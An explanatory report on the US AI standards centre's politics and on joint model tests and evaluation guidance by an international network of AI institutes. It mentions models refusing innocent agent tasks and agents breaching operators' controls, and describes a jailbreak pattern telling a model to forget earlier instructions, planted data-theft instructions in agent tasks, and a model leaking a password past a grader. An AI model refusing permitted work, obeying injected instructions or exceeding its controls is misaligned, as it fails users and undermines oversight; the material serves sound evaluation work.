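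Oduro, of the research group Data & Society, wrote in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (2025) that the renamed centre seemed interested in "capture" rather than collaboration, and that its message to other countries was to do what America says, "or else". Oduro also objected to whose interests the centre would serve. Its new mission named industry as its main constituency. At the November 2023 workshop that preceded the original institute, NIST had proposed a working group on society and technology. It became a group on safety and security, and in Oduro's account concerns about bias and discrimination lost ground after that.

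This objection is about legitimacy. People in Kenya or Brazil who live with a standard have no vote in the country that wrote it, and a mandate to dominate gives them little hope of being heard. Oduro concedes that it would be naive to think the earlier institute had no such ambitions. That institute did at least promise to work with academics, civil society and allies.

Oduro wrote that the new mandate put the international network "into question", but the AI Security Institute still listed the United States among the network's ten members in July 2026. That month the centre also published a joint assessment with the British. The centre has no authority abroad, so it is unclear what "or else" could mean unless the threat comes from other parts of the US government.

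Scott and Pan report that allies fear Washington would have a "kill switch" if their hospitals and ministries ran on American AI, and could use it to win a diplomatic dispute. Within two weeks of their brief, the US government banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a new model from Anthropic. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". Whatever its purpose, the ban showed that access to an American model can depend on a decision in Washington.

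The United States cannot revoke access to a published test method, so a government that falls out with it can keep using the method, as it can keep using the AES encryption standard. This is a good reason to keep standards separate from exports. The dominance strategy links them, so a country that distrusts American exports may come to distrust the standards too.

Scott and Pan want to keep the strategy but change how America pursues it. They advise the government to talk about its reliability rather than its superiority, write security standards with allies, and take those standards to international bodies such as ISO. Some governments want to favour local suppliers over American ones, but Scott and Pan called this "more a risk than a reality" in early 2026.

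The mandate also creates a problem by having the centre both measure American models and represent American interests against foreign regulators. If the centre reports that a model is safe enough to need no special rules, a regulator in Brussels can't easily tell whether this is a finding or a negotiating position. The delegates who rejected the NSA's ciphers had the same difficulty, because the NSA both protected communications and broke into them.

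Outsiders can check some of the centre's work. When it tests a downloadable model, anyone with enough computing power can run similar tests. Its tests of unreleased American models are harder to check, because foreign laboratories usually can't get access to those models. The centre's verdicts on Chinese models have not all been unfavourable. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called that Chinese model probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

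### Money, leadership and the White House

The centre's budget is small relative to its ambitions. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year. The American figure is the same as in 2024.

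The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after roughly three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in.

These weaknesses make the mandate harder to carry out. International committees work slowly, and a delegation gains influence by sending the same well-informed people to meeting after meeting, which is difficult for an organisation that changes leaders every few months. Lack of money may matter less, since outside cryptographers tested the AES candidates without pay, but the centre could hope for similar help only on the work it publishes.

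Control of the centre has been shifting towards the White House. In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior officials there to work under Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the government had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

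Critics fear that politicians could now change or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Greater prominence is plausible, because other agencies and companies are more likely to cooperate with a body that speaks for the White House. The official's complaint about coordination suggests that the centre was being left out of decisions. Congress decides budgets, so more money is less certain. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, has also urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

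The arrangement probably does more harm than good abroad. Foreign users of a technical standard want to know that the people who wrote it would report an inconvenient result. An official who reports to the president's advisers has less distance from the White House than NIST could claim.

### What the centre stopped publishing

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including Cairncross, had told the centre to pause public reports on its reviews of AI models while the government implemented Executive Order 14409. Trump had signed the order a week earlier, and it set up a separate, classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The officials worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the Journal's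 report, the centre would continue testing internally and working with other agencies.

In a letter on 30 June, Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI resume publishing research on frontier AI models "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that publishing findings helps American researchers and warns businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

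The centre continued to publish model assessments, however. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) released it on 17 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on another Chinese model, and they updated it on 12 August. So the pause either did not cover every model review or had exceptions.

In October the centre, which is part of NIST, joined the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in issuing *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices deal with AI agents that breach their operator's controls by taking significant actions nobody told them to take. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. One is to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work.

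On 28 October Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test developed with the centre under a 2025 research agreement. Its 600 questions have answers that could help either a legitimate chemist or someone making a weapon. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested about 30 leading models. They generally got about half the questions right, and the best got 67 per cent. The researchers had expected models to answer more readily when the benefit was high and the risk low, but found no such pattern. Models usually answered even when they identified a question as one that might be dangerous.

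On 24 November, NIST used *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) to ask for comments on a draft guide to measuring how much a model helps its users.

The Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote on 8 November that the centre had "stopped publishing its research". The centre appears to have stopped publishing only those reports devoted to American companies' new models. It still uses these models for comparison. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 compared that model with named models from OpenAI and Anthropic, while its text on Kimi K3 gives only an average for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models".

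There may be a sound security reason for this pattern. The most capable models are American, so details of what they can do may be the most useful to an attacker, whereas anyone can download GLM-5.2 and find out what it can do. But the US government may also want to publicise its rivals' faults and keep quiet about its own companies'. A foreign institute can't tell which explanation is right without seeing the unpublished reports. Joint work with Britain helps a little, because a second government has seen at least some of the evidence.

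The pause also makes it harder for the centre to show other institutes the value of its methods. An institute deciding whether to copy a test wants to see what it reveals about the models its own citizens use, and in most countries those include American ones.

### "Super intelligence"

Trump had complained since at least July 2025 that the word "artificial" undersold the technology. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that American documents, "and hopefully the world's", would now say "super intelligence", adding, "Let's see if I have any power." A week later he signed an order directing the executive branch to use "super intelligence" and "SI" as far as the law permits, and not to "acknowledge" the old terms. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes both the speech and the order.

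American diplomats received instructions to change the wording in their documents and negotiating positions. In October a State Department cable extended the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but exempted legal language and historical records, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026).

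Researchers already use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. The order applies the word to any AI, including a spam filter, which is a problem for technical readers. A sentence about "controls for superintelligence" might now concern a distant danger or an ordinary office product, depending on who wrote it. The abbreviation "SI" is a further problem for NIST, America's national measurement institute, because in measurement it has long stood for the International System of Units, which includes the metre and the kilogram.

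So far, the change in terminology seems more of a nuisance than a serious barrier. The October guidance defines an "SI agent" as a system that combines a generative model with software that gives it tools, which is what other institutes call an AI agent. Readers who know this can substitute one term for the other, but searching for documents is harder when half of them use a different term. The new term has also been applied to earlier work. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) presents the findings of a workshop held in May, four months before Trump announced the term.

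Joint documents are more awkward. When the British and American bodies assessed Kimi K3 in July, they could both write "AI". In a similar paper today, one side would have to adopt the other's terminology, or both would have to use two sets of terms. Members of the Network would face the same choice in every joint document.

The episode is also a test of American influence. Changing a word is far easier than changing a laboratory's methods, but nobody gains by changing it alone. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit, and Mark Zuckerberg used the new term on an earnings call. Both run American companies with a great deal of business before the US government. In October, by contrast, Britain and Canada renewed what they still called an "AI security partnership".

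### Whether other countries use American guidance

The strongest evidence that American guidance on AI can spread comes from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which predates the centre. NIST published it in January 2023, after a public consultation. The framework is voluntary and has four parts, which the Longterm Wiki lists as Govern, Map, Measure and Manage.

A hospital that wants software to decide which patients a doctor should see first could apply the framework as follows. Under Govern, it decides who is responsible for the system and who may switch it off. Under Map, it identifies where it will use the software and whom a mistake could hurt. Under Measure, it tests how often the software misses a serious case, and whether it misses more of them in some groups of patients. Under Manage, it decides which problems to fix first and what to do if they persist. None of these steps depends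 on American law, so the framework is easy to use in other countries. But it sets no maximum error rate, so a hospital can follow every step and still buy a poor product.

In 2023 Singapore and NIST mapped the framework to AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework, and in 2024 Japan and the United States mapped it to Japan's AI guidelines for business. Each mapping, or "crosswalk", is a table that lists the parts of one document beside the matching parts of the other. If 30 of a framework's 40 requirements have a match, a company that has already met those 30 can concentrate on the other ten.

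The mappings show that foreign officials took the American framework seriously enough to spend time on it. They are weak evidence of dominance, because both governments kept their own documents, and a good mapping makes it easier to do so. In the original test-method table, B gets 2 by adopting A's method. If a mapping preserves more than half the value of comparability, B gets more than 2 by keeping its own method and using the mapping. The mappings also don't show how many companies in Singapore or Japan have changed their practices.

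American politics also affects the framework's content. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Other countries can keep using the 2023 version, but they now know that the content of the next one can depend on an American election.

Attention abroad has meanwhile turned to London. In April 2026, the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, as saying afterwards that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from the institute. Kendall had reason to promote her own country's institute, but the interest is unsurprising, since it had results on a model that was causing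 widespread concern.

The American centre may do better with methods than with results. It already runs an initiative on standards for AI agents, which Scott and Pan want it to take to ISO. It has also drafted a guide on uplift, the help a model gives people beyond what they could already do. Every institute faces the problem of measuring uplift, which is harder than it sounds.

Suppose an institute gives 100 novices a difficult laboratory task. Fifty can use only the internet, and five of them succeed. The other 50 can also use a model, and 12 succeed. One institute could report that the model raised the success rate by 14 percentage points, and another that it multiplied the rate by 2.4. Both would be right, but the second sounds more alarming. Because the groups are small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about 28 points, so the model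 may not have helped. The result also depends on how much practice the novices had with the model and how long they had to finish.

An agreed procedure for such studies would let institutes debate danger without also disputing the calculations. It would reveal no secrets about any company's model, and a country could adopt it without buying American chips. NIST is taking comments on the draft until 22 February 2027.

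## The international network of institutes and its joint tests

The American centre's draft guide on measuring uplift will spread abroad only if other institutes try it and find it useful. They can already compare methods through the international network the centre belongs to, which has published three joint tests of AI models.

### From Seoul to San Francisco

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union declared that they would cooperate on the science of AI safety. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the countries as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), Gina Raimondo and the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, announced in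 September that Kenya would be the last founding member. Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but were not members when the network launched. The EU's seat does not explain their absence, since France is also in the EU and has its own seat.

The network's founders met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) names the United States as the first chair and lists three subjects for joint work: the risks of AI-generated content, tests of foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on), and risk assessments for advanced systems. Jackson's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (2024) reports that the launch also brought more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content.

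In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called themselves "technical organisations" and said they hoped to "catalyze a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety". The statement commits them to very little. The Network has no legal personality, so it can't hire staff or sign a contract in its own name. Its members pay no dues and cast no votes, and nobody can penalise a member for staying away. The United States, the first chair, took no part in the joint test of July 2025. That December the members dropped "safety" from the Network's name and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

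### Unequal members

Most members have no legal power over companies, although the EU's AI Office does. The members' resources also differ. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found no public record that it has its own computing power. They also reviewed the reports on all three joint tests, and the table summarises what they found about each member's role.

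| Member | First trial (Nov 2024) | Languages and hacking (Feb 2025) | AI agents (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Singapore** | Led, ran tests | Led, ran tests | Led, ran tests |
| **United Kingdom** | Led, ran tests | Led hacking tests, ran them | Led hacking tests, ran them |
| **United States** | Led, ran tests | Commented on hacking results | Absent |
| **Japan** | Role not recorded | Co-led, ran own tests | Translated and graded |
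| **Australia** | Role not recorded | Ran own tests | Ran own tests |
| **France** | Role not recorded | Supplied a hacking test, graded | Wrote tasks, ran own tests |
| **South Korea** | Role not recorded | Translated and graded | Ran own tests |
| **European Union** | Role not recorded | Commented on results | Ran hacking tests |
| **Canada** | Role not recorded | Translated and graded | Translated and graded |
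| **Kenya** | Role not recorded | Graded | Wrote tasks, graded |

A member short of specialists can bring them in from other organisations. For the test of AI agents, Australia drew on its national science agency's data laboratory, a university and three smaller research organisations and firms, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*. Adan and colleagues estimate that Australia had 14 of the report's authors, more than Singapore or Britain.

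Other countries have founded institutes since the launch. Germany's National Security Council decided to create one in June 2026, and Wählisch reports that the issue drew wider attention during a public debate about whether criminals could use Claude Mythos against German banks. The institute will study the abilities and risks of advanced models and work with other countries on common standards. Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt and Saarbrücken all want to host it. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants it to look only at threats that the most advanced models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence also want it to cover privacy and the use of AI in workplaces, hospitals and policing. By September the government had not decided which authority, if any, could order a company to act on the institute's findings.

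Germany could contribute to a joint test without settling any of this. It would need people who can read a model's answers in German, which neither of the Network's two larger exercises covered.

### The first trial

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to find out whether they would get the same score. Anyone can download and run this open-weight model, so the institutes did not need Meta's cooperation. Their technical staff met every week. The tests were public and mostly easy. One of them, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems, and the institutes acknowledged that it was probably too easy for leading models.

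The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives Singapore's first result on GSM8K as 89.9 per cent, compared with 94.8 for Britain and 96.4 for the United States. The results differed even though all three had shown the model eight worked examples and told it to reason in steps, and the American and Singaporean examples were identical.

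The institutes exchanged code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gap to two settings. One was the limit on answer length, which can cut a model off before it reaches its conclusion. The other was the rule a program uses to pick the final number out of the text. If the program picks the wrong number, it marks a correct solution as wrong. Once the institutes aligned these settings, Singapore's score rose to 96.2, even though the model had not become any better at arithmetic.

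The second disagreement was not due to a mistake. SQuAD 2.0 is a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, and a model loses marks for inventing one. Its F1 score combines precision (how much of the model's answer is right) with recall (how much of the right answer the model gives). If the correct answer is "in 1912" and the model writes "in April 1912", two of its three words are right and it includes the whole correct answer, so its F1 is 0.8.

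| Institute | Instructions to the model | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| **United Kingdom** | Basic, no examples | 73.3 |
| **Singapore** | Basic, four examples | 77.5 |
| **United States** | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The Americans had spent extra time improving their instructions, and their score was more than nine points above the British one. Debugging can't remove this difference because it comes from elicitation. An institute might prefer the British figure if it wants to know how a model performs for an ordinary user, but would prefer the American figure if it wants to know the most a model can do. The members discussed reporting a range of results across different instructions, which is more honest than choosing one number but harder to put into a regulation.

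The United States also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. Members discussing these results suggested working with native speakers, and that suggestion became the basis of the next exercise.

### A joint test in ten languages

The second exercise is the best documented. The Network presented its first results in Paris in February 2025, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole procedure.

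The members first picked two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, and took 699 prompts from three existing collections. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its rules. A typical jailbreaking prompt gives the model a secret password, tells it not to reveal the password, and then tells it to forget all earlier instructions.

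The institutes then translated the prompts from English into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They often began with machine translation and had native speakers correct it. They agreed to leave names, computer code and ciphers unchanged. They produced more than 6,000 new prompts, though they translated only part of the set into some languages.

Singapore then fixed the settings and ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its own evaluation software. Japan and Australia reran the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems as a check. A third language model graded every answer as acceptable or unacceptable and recorded whether it was a refusal. People at each institute also graded the answers in their own languages, using a guide from Singapore, and explained any disagreement with the automatic grader. The final scores used the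 human grades. Singapore led the overall analysis, and the members wrote separate chapters on their languages.

On average, people judged 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The models did slightly worse in most languages than in English, though results in every language were within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. Of the 251 jailbreaking prompts in Japan's tests, about 160 (63.7 per cent) succeeded against one model in Japanese and 66 (26.3 per cent) in English. On another set of 48 questions, the same model gave acceptable answers 91.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 89.6 per cent in English, a difference of one answer.

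Some of the differences in results between languages came from the test itself. In the Malay translation, a request to forge someone's handwriting became a request to copy it, which sounds innocent. Canada's graders noticed that a prompt about pirating *The Waste Land* made no sense under Canadian law, because the copyright on T. S. Eliot's work expired there in 2016. One model answered Cantonese prompts entirely in English half the time. In French, a model that failed to decode a hidden message gave a harmless wrong answer. The rules counted that as acceptable, so a model can score well on safety because it doesn't understand the question.

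### How the grader changes the score

The automatic grader disagreed with people more than 5 per cent of the time in six of the ten languages. The rate was highest in Japanese, at 18.9 per cent, followed by Telugu at 15 per cent. Most often, a model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the grader passed the response because of the warning. In one French test, the grader recorded a successful refusal when a model declined to reveal a password but offered to remind the user that it was not "Delta012", which was the correct password.

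Japan published enough detail to show the effect on a score. The figures below cover 400 Japanese answers from each model to the prompts on crime, privacy and intellectual property.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Unacceptable, according to the automatic grader** | 41 | 11 |
| **Unacceptable, according to people** | 81 | 30 |
| **Acceptable score with the automatic grader** | 89.75% | 97.25% |
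| **Acceptable score with human graders** | 79.75% | 92.5% |

People also rejected every answer the automatic grader rejected, but the grader missed 40 of the 81 bad answers from Model 1 and 19 of the 30 from Model 2. A government that required 85 per cent of answers to pass would approve Model 1 if it used the automatic grader and reject it if it used people. The choice of grader also changes Model 2's lead over Model 1, which is 7.5 percentage points with the automatic grader and 12.75 with people.

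Human graders are not a perfect standard either. In this exercise they could see the automatic verdict and the model's name, which may have influenced them. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and sometimes one changed an earlier decision. Most languages had few reviewers, and Telugu and Farsi had one each. French and English graders also judged very similar answers about how a fictional hacker might disable copyright protection differently, because the French grader thought the answer was detailed enough to act on.

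Britain led separate hacking tests on Mistral Large in the same exercise. The tests used one set of instructions and one program, Inspect, from the start. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), this saved time that members would otherwise have spent reconciling results, as they had in the first trial.

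### Testing AI agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents, which can use tools to send an email or move money. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that testing agents was considerably harder than testing conversation. The tools were simulated, so no one would be defrauded if an agent agreed to commit fraud.

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were innocent, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data. A third kind was risky by accident, such as a request to publish a list of messages when one contained a password.

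One agent passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other 23 per cent, both lower than the figures for conversation. An agent could fail a task without doing harm, because refusing an innocent task counted as a failure, and so did some cases in which the agent couldn't use its tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks.

The translators had to deal with program code this time. If they translated a person's name in the task but left it in English in the simulated address book, the agent could not find the person. Some agents noticed that the situation was artificial. One made up personal details for a US social security number application and added that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically".

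The members used two automatic graders instead of one and kept the graders' verdicts off the main sheet that human reviewers filled in. The graders and reviewers disagreed 15 to 41 per cent of the time, depending on the grader and the language. Disagreement probably increased mostly because the tasks were harder to judge than conversation, but reviewers may also have felt freer to disagree when they could no longer see the automatic verdict beside their own.

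Britain led the hacking part, which measured how much the test settings affect results. Australia, Britain and the EU gave two open-weight models 40 professional-level challenges from the Cybench collection and 79 easier ones from Intercode. They ran each challenge ten times, then varied one setting at a time. The United States did not take part, but the version of Cybench used in the test came from the American centre, so an institute can evidently influence a joint test through its software without participating.

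Most settings had little effect. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference. One of the models used up its allowance of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write) in 81 per cent of its failures on Cybench, but doubling the allowance barely raised its score, so it had mostly been wasting the tokens.

The number of attempts mattered much more. On 45 of the 79 Intercode challenges, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. An institute that counts a challenge as solved when any attempt succeeds would count all 45, while one that requires every attempt to succeed would count none. The choice of rule changes the score by 57 percentage points for the same set of attempts. Two institutes that publish a "success rate" without giving the rule could therefore report contradictory figures that are both correct.

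### Better methods, but no verdicts on models

The joint tests gave the institutes practical knowledge that they could hardly have got by exchanging documents. Each institute in the first trial could have published its GSM8K score in good faith, and readers could not have known that Singapore's was more than six points too low. In response to what they learned, the members agreed on settings earlier, used a second grader and hid the automatic verdicts. When they met in San Diego in late 2025, they agreed that evaluators should report how they drew out a model's abilities, check transcripts for faults and consider different languages, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

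Staff gained experience too. There is no record of France, South Korea or the EU running models in February 2025, but all three ran them in July. Kenya went from grading answers to writing ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Japan, which ran its own tests in February, only translated and graded in July.

No exercise led to a decision about a model's release. The models were already on the market, and the Network warned readers in February 2025 not to treat the results as a judgement on whether any system was unsafe or fit for release. American and British tests of unreleased models take place outside these exercises.

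The reports also conceal which model did worse. Vij and colleagues name Mistral Large and Gemma 2 but label their scores only A and B, and Seah and colleagues don't name the models at all. This made cooperation easier, because Mistral is French and Google, which makes Gemma, is American, and neither government had to sign a report that embarrassed its own industry. But a ministry can't use the results to choose between the two models.

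### Too slow, too broad and too centralised

A week after the launch, Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, suggested that politics in the two leading countries might hold the Network back. The Network still completed two more exercises by July 2025. However, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no later published exercise as of October 2026, a gap of fifteen months, which is long given how quickly models improve.

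The Network's defenders can reply that its members spent part of that time writing shared guidance. They can also argue that lessons about method outlast the models tested, though this is only partly true. A lenient grader is a problem with any model, but the finding that extra tokens barely help came from models that did poorly on the hardest challenges. A stronger model might do better with more tokens, so somebody has to repeat the experiment.

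*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) advised members to choose urgent subjects on which they could achieve more together than separately, and suggested companies' safety frameworks as one. The joint tests' prompts about plagiarism and tax evasion are hard to defend as urgent. Testing in several languages is easier to defend, because few institutes could find qualified readers of Kiswahili, Korean and Farsi on their own staff, and without such readers the automatic graders' errors would have gone unnoticed.

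*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* criticises the leading institutes' control over the joint tests. In every exercise, the institutes that led also ran the models and built the analysis tools. Kenya wrote tasks, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring rules. The automatic graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Network has no Indian member. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues want every participant to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of a test. They acknowledge that the records don't show whether Kenya wanted a larger role, and that there is no record of Canada, a rich country, running models either.

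Scores are easy to compare when a single laboratory runs every test with the same settings, but this removes the cross-check between institutes that made the first trial useful. If Singapore alone had run GSM8K in 2024, its score of 89.9 per cent might have stood. A second institute could restore much of that protection with modest extra effort by repeating a sample of each test, as Japan and Australia showed in two of the ten languages.

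## The Network's shared guidance on evaluating AI models

By late 2025 the Network's members had run three joint tests but had not written a guide for others who wanted to test a model. They finished that guide in July 2026, building on an American draft. It is the clearest case so far of the American centre's methods spreading abroad.

### San Diego and the February list

The American centre hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025, alongside a large AI research conference. On 9 December the UK government announced the Network's new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain's role as coordinator. The official reason was the Network's "evolving priorities" and how fast the technology was developing.

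In February 2026 the members published eight points of agreement and five open questions, which the UK AI Security Institute set out on its website. Some of the agreed points are almost self-evident, such as that an evaluation needs a clear purpose. Others, if followed, would change many published reports. The members agreed that evaluators should describe each test separately, give enough detail for someone else to repeat it, state how uncertain the result is, and explain the main findings in terms a non-specialist can follow.

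The open questions were harder:

- Should every evaluation start from a "risk model", a theory of how the ability under test could lead to real harm?
- What should an evaluator with little money do first?
- How much can evaluators disclose about their methods without helping an attacker?
- How flexible should report templates be?
- How should evaluators test a whole AI product, as opposed to the model inside it?

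The Americans claimed much of the credit. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the agreement "reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts", including a draft guide that the centre had published two weeks earlier. The British account does not mention the draft. The draft appeared about eight weeks after the San Diego meeting, so CAISI and the Network may have influenced each other. By July the American influence was clearer, because the Network's own guide named the draft as the most notable of the texts it built on.

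### What the Network took from NIST AI 800-2

The draft's full name is NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a method of scoring the answers. In an automated evaluation, software scores the answers, and that software is often another language model. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments from 30 January to 31 March 2026. The centre wrote the guide mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, buy or test AI systems, and nobody has to follow it.

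*Best Practice*, the guide that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed for their Seoul meeting in July, is for a narrower audience of third-party evaluators, who test models that other organisations have built. It cites the American text about ten times, still in its January version. The table compares the two documents, and its description of the American draft relies partly on Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which goes through the draft practice by practice.

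| Subject in the American draft | Treatment in the Network's guide |
|---|---|
| **Defining objectives** | Kept |
| **Selecting benchmarks** | Kept, for benchmarks that already exist |
| **Designing the test procedure** | Kept, with a separate and more detailed section on elicitation |
| **Running tests and tracking results** | Kept, with advice on logs from a joint British-American paper |
| **Debugging** | Kept |
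| **Statistical analysis** | Reduced to scattered advice, such as reporting confidence intervals |
| **Sharing data and qualifying claims** | No section of its own |
| **AI agents** | Out of scope, with a reference back to the American draft |

The Network kept the first two of the draft's three parts and dropped most of the third, on analysing and reporting results. This is a large omission because several of the points agreed in February were about reporting. The guide also gives no advice on testing in several languages, although this was one of the eight points and the Network had learned more about it than about almost anything else.

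The additions came largely from Britain and Singapore. The guide recommends a British procedure for elicitation and Singaporean advice on automatic graders, and it suggests evaluation software from both countries, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. It also uses the British term "capability elicitation" where the American draft has "performance optimisation".

### Choosing what to measure

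An evaluator should first write down why it is running the test and what ability it wants to measure. "Medical knowledge" is too vague. If a Kenyan hospital uses English exam questions to test a model for its Swahili-speaking wards, a low score could reflect weak English or weak medical knowledge. The Network advises evaluators to define the ability precisely, state what the test leaves out, and measure the ability's components separately.

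They can then survey the public benchmarks. The guide tells them to read some of the questions instead of trusting the benchmark's title, and to check that the questions are hard enough, because a benchmark on which every leading model scores 97 per cent can't distinguish between them. The benchmark must also have enough questions to detect the difference that matters, and the developer's training data should not have contained the answers.

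Wanting to automate grading may also lead evaluators to test abilities that software can grade instead of the ones they care about. If they do use an automatic grader, they should compare its grades with human grades on a representative sample. The joint tests had made the value of this check obvious.

### Two evaluators, one model

The Network advises evaluators who compare models to always score the answers in the same way. They need not always give every model the same instructions and settings, because instructions that suit one model may limit another's performance.

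Suppose evaluators A and B give the same model the same 100 science questions, with four attempts at each. A reports a score of 64 per cent and B reports 80 per cent.

B's records show that the model answered 60 questions correctly on all four attempts, 20 on two of the four, and 20 on none. B counted a question as solved if any attempt succeeded, so its score was 60 + 20 = 80. A had averaged all the attempts, which would give B a score of 60 + 10 = 70. B can calculate this from its records without running the model again.

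That leaves six points. A had tested the model at low reasoning effort and B at high. This setting controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. When A repeats the test at the high setting, it gets 68.

| | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| **As first reported** | 64% | 80% |
| **Both average the four attempts** | 64% | 70% |
| **Both also use high reasoning effort** | 68% | 70% |

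The last two points may well be luck. If the model has a 50% chance of being right on each attempt at the 20 questions where its answers vary, two runs with the same setup will differ by at least two points about one time in four.

As in the joint tests, neither original score was a mistake. B's rule suits someone worried about an attacker, who can try four answers and keep the one that works. A's low setting shows how a cheap version of the product performs.

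The Princeton University researchers would object that even the agreed figure does not show how predictably a model fails. A second model that always gets the same 70 questions right and the other 30 wrong would also score 70 per cent. Its users could learn which questions to keep away from it, whereas the first model fails unpredictably on 20 questions. The researchers tested 14 leading models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They wanted NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement rather than an option that evaluators weigh against cost. The same objection applies to the Network's guide, which recommends several attempts per question but lets the number depend on the evaluator's budget.

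### Getting a model to do its best

An evaluator who keeps trying new instructions and settings until the model does better may mistake a lucky score for a real improvement. Suppose B now tries ten wordings of its instructions, with one attempt per question, and none of them makes any real difference. The model's score will still vary around 70, because chance decides the 20 wavering questions. The best of the ten scores will be about 73 on average, so B will overstate the model's ability if it reports that score.

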